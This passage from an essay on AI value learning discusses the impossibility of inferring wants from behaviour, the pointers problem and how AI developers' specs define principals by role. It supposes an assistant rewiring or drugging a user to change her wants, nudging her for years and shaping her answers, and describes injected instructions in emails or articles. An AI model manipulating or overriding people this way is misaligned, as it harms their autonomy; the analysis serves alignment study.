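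As an illustration with invented figures, suppose Alice's life is worth 10 by her real wants if the assistant leaves her alone. After the alteration, it would be worth 9 by her real wants and 200 by the new ones. If the assistant gives a 1% chance to the new wants being the ones that count, altering her has an expected value of

0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91.

The assistant therefore alters her, although it is 99% sure that this makes her life worse.

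That example assumes Alice pursues her own wants perfectly. If she doesn't, the assistant can gain even when it is certain what she wants. Suppose she keeps putting off booking the boat, so her life is worth only 7. An assistant that rewires her brain to stop her procrastinating raises that to 10. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human".

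The paper acknowledges that its model doesn't capture self-determination, and its definition of overriding shows this. An AI overrides Alice's wants when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves them badly. By this definition, leaving her to procrastinate overrides her wants, but rewiring her brain does not.

Like most people, Alice doesn't want anybody to rewire her brain, so the surgery goes against what she really wants. But this protects her only if the assistant has learned how strongly she objects, and an assistant that underestimates her objection will perform the surgery.

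The engineers also have to decide which version of Alice the assistant should serve. If it serves Alice as she is today, it gains nothing from the drug, which is why PreDCA uses what she wanted before the AI could affect her. But the assistant may then try to stop her from changing in ordinary ways. If today's Alice loves sailing, and a later Alice who prefers gardening would sell the boat, the assistant has a reason to hide the gardening books, unless today's Alice cares more about being free to change her mind than about the boat.

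If the assistant serves whoever Alice is tomorrow, it can choose who that will be. The drugged Alice will sincerely say she is glad the assistant gave her the drug, so her later approval can't justify giving it to her.

Most people would want a rule between these two. We accept that a friend has changed her mind after an honest argument, but not after somebody has spiked her drink. An assistant could follow a similar rule by asking today's Alice to approve any change before making it. This would stop the drug, but it would do less to stop an assistant that nudges her a little every day for years, because no single conversation looks like a change that needs approval.

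Even asking Alice what she wants can influence her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's answers, as evidence that people's judgments of their own values are unstable. An assistant that chooses the order of its questions to Alice can partly determine her answers.

### Wants about things that may not exist

Even if the assistant has found the right Alice and left her unaltered, it still has to work out what she wants. John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* that this is harder than it looks, because people's wants are about things in their own world models. We can only infer most of what we care about, including other people's happiness, and some of the things we infer may not exist.

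Wentworth's example is somebody who cares about the happiness of ghosts. Suppose Alice wants her grandmother's ghost to be at peace. She doesn't just want to believe that it is, so a fake séance wouldn't give her what she wants. But if there are no ghosts, nothing else would either. An assistant that plans with Alice's world model will make bad predictions, but in its own model the word "ghost" doesn't refer to anything.

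The assistant could try to avoid the problem by showing Alice pictures of possible futures and asking her to rank them. Wentworth imagines two futures, one of which contains a genocide in a distant country. Most pictures of the two futures look the same, so she ranks those pictures equally. If a few show news reports of mass graves and she ranks those low, the assistant may learn that she wants genocides to stay out of the news.

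The AI could instead ask the person to rank its possible actions, but then she has to predict their effects, which is the kind of work she wanted help with. Some actions may not fit into her world model, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into anyone's a thousand years ago. If the AI watches what she does instead, it may miss some of what she cares about, such as the happiness of strangers whom none of her choices will ever affect.

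Most of what Alice wants is less troublesome. Wentworth thinks even an alien with a very different world model would recognise trees, because they form a repeating pattern and examining one tells you about others. Alice's boat and her brother should be just as easy to recognise, although what she wants for her brother may not be. If she wants him to be happy, an assistant with a better theory of psychology may find that his daily mood and his satisfaction with his life are separate, and that she has never considered which she cares about.

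So the diamond problem does recur for Alice's wants, and premise 1 fits them much better than it fits her name. She thinks about what she wants in the terms of her own ontology, which is an early one. The diamond maximizer's programmers could at least have chosen a better ontology before they wrote its goal, but Alice's engineers have to work with the one she has.

Alice, however, can rebind her own goals. If she learns that there are no ghosts, she may decide that she really cared about a promise to look after her grandmother's roses. Nobody needs a general rule for this, because she can work it out when the time comes. But the assistant has to tell her that there are no ghosts, and it can choose how to do so, which gives it a reason to mention the roses if they are easy to look after.

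### What behaviour leaves open

An assistant could also try to work out Alice's wants by watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this can't succeed without further assumptions, however much she does and however carefully the assistant watches. They split a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour in every possible situation is her policy π, and an explanation of it is any pair for which

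*p*(*R*) = π.

For any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly this policy. The proof is very short, because one such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Suppose Alice goes sailing every Saturday. All of these explanations predict it equally well:

| How Alice chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Sensibly, with some human biases | To sail |
| She sails whatever she wants | Nothing |
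| She does whatever is most rewarding at that moment | To do exactly what she does |
| She does whatever serves her wants worst | Not to sail |

More data won't rule out any of the reward functions that fit Alice's behavior, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows what she would do in every situation. Whatever the AI does, at least one of these reward functions would rate its choice at least half as bad as the worst choice it could have made.

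Most of the rows in the table look contrived, but preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, does little to rule them out. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce everything Alice does. Once a program contains that, adding "and she wants nothing" takes very little extra code. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that, in any reasonable programming language, the contrived explanations are nearly as short as the shortest possible explanation.

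They also showed that reversing both the wants and the way of choosing, as in the last row, adds little to the explanation's length. This result is weaker than it sounds, because if each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, as in the Solomonoff prior, just ten extra bits make the reversed explanation about a thousand times less likely than the original.

The explanation that Alice wants nothing is more worrying, because it may be much shorter than the sensible one. A sensible explanation has to describe her biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. If they are right, a preference for simplicity counts against it. Otherwise, it is one of several explanations of nearly the same length, and simplicity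 gives little help in choosing among them.

Looking inside Alice's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example with a different Alice, who is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand could beat, and she stays in even though Bob is betting confidently. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will.

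She acts the same way in both cases, but the program in her head is different. One version estimates her chances from the cards and has her stay in if they are above 50%, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and has her stay in if they are below 50%. Anyone who could read the program would know what she wanted if they knew which part represented the cards and which represented Bob. Finding those parts in a human brain is another pointer problem.

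People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, which they didn't learn from observation alone. Engineers could give an AI the same assumptions. The proof therefore shows only that somebody has to decide how an AI should interpret Alice, and the AI may still be able to learn what she wants.

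### Inferring one want from another

De Font-Reaulx (2025) is more optimistic in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. You can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if you have never seen that person near one, because you know that people want to stay healthy and that scorpions sting. An AI could similarly infer wants it has never observed from the ones it knows about.

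De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. The value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself, plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes she cares about. With invented figures, suppose that flu is worth −100 to her and that she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't value the vaccine for its own sake, it is worth

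(−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6.

An AI that recorded only "Miriam likes vaccines" wouldn't know why she wanted one, so it couldn't infer that she would also want to avoid people with the flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that reasoning from why people want things would also let an AI work out that they don't want some catastrophe that has never happened.

This helps with wants that leave no trace in behaviour, but it doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result. If a man picks up a can of anchovies in a shop, de Font-Reaulx would have the AI use prior information, such as that he hates anchovies, to conclude that he probably meant to take tuna. Such information about what people want is the sort of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann think an AI needs and can't get from behaviour alone.

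The approach does suggest what to do about some ghosts. If Alice wants the ghost to be at peace only because an unhappy ghost might frighten her children, the assistant can ignore the ghost and make sure nothing frightens the children. The rule for rebinding is to go back to the purpose behind the want. This rule fails if she cares about the ghost for its own sake. It could never have helped the diamond maximizer, which doesn't want diamond for any further purpose.

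De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do about wants that depend on false beliefs. For example, a smoker might keep smoking only because they think it's harmless. An assistant that fetches their cigarettes does what the smoker wants now, while one that refuses acts for a better-informed smoker who doesn't exist yet.

### Doing only what Alice says

Alice's assistant could avoid much of this by following her explicit instructions instead of trying to satisfy her unspoken wants. It doesn't have to decide what to do about ghosts unless she gives it an order about them. An order like "Book the boat for Saturday" contains only a few terms that a new world model could disrupt. Taking her at her word still assumes something about how to interpret her, but much less than a complete theory of her biases would.

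The assistant would still have to interpret what Alice says. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. Alice's instructions also use her own ontology, so "keep the ghost out of the attic" is no easier to follow than her wish for the ghost to be at peace. And if the engineers reward the assistant for completing her instructions, it has an incentive to steer her towards easy ones.

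The main advantage of an assistant that waits for instructions is that its mistakes tend to be smaller. Alice can object after it carries out each instruction, although objecting won't restore any files it has deleted. An assistant that acts on a theory of everything she wants may do a great deal before she notices an error.

### How today's assistants know whom to serve

The companies that make AI assistants don't define the people they serve by their bodies or memories. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation. A developer who builds an app and then uses it has both roles.

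A principal doesn't have to be human. When one copy of Claude directs several others, it acts as their operator or user. Other people and AIs in a conversation are not principals unless they have one of these roles. For example, if Claude translates for Alice, it should be considerate to the person she is talking to, but it works for Alice. If she shows Claude an email containing instructions, Claude should treat them as information, not orders.

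OpenAI builds the roles into the format of the conversation. Each message has a label showing whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer, a user, the assistant itself or a tool such as a web browser. The application sets the label, and the model can't change it. OpenAI's messages outrank the developer's, which outrank the user's. Web pages and quoted text have no authority unless a principal gives them some. When a developer builds a product on the model, the model "has no way of knowing" whether there is a separate user.

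OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is based on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Defining principals by role avoids nearly all the trouble with describing Alice. It doesn't matter whether she has replaced her atoms, has a twin or has branched into two women, because the assistant serves whoever writes in the user role. New physics shouldn't matter either, because the label on a message is part of the model's input, and De Blanc noted that an agent whose goal concerns only its own inputs never has an ontological crisis.

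But an assistant that relies on such labels is like the one that checks the chair every time it acts. Beth becomes the user if she sits down at Alice's unlocked laptop, and so does Alice's brother if Alice dies and he knows her password. This is reasonable for a company that sells the same assistant to millions of people, and passwords keep most strangers out, but the model is relying on the password system to identify Alice.

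People also try to pass off their own instructions as a principal's, and researchers have found that assistants sometimes obey them. If it is unclear where an instruction came from, OpenAI wants the assistant to ask the user before doing anything that could have serious consequences. This works well when the instruction was hidden in an article the user pasted in, because whoever wrote the article can't answer the question. It doesn't work when the impostor is at the keyboard, because the impostor can answer with a lie.

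Roles determine whom the assistant should listen to, but not what that person wants. Anthropic asks Claude to consider the purpose behind a request, the standards a user wouldn't think to mention, and the user's long-term wellbeing. OpenAI has also moved further from literal instructions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI "intend and value", and that current models don't yet fully follow the new guidelines. An assistant that follows either company's guidelines still has to decide what to do about Alice's ghost.

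Roles do not remove every named principal either. Anthropic tells Claude to assume by default that it is not talking to Anthropic, and to be suspicious of unverified claims that it is. But it also wants Claude to stop if a request to stop really comes from Anthropic. To follow both rules, Claude has to recognise one particular organisation. If Anthropic split into two companies that disagreed about whether Claude should stop, Claude would face the same problem as an assistant with two Alices.
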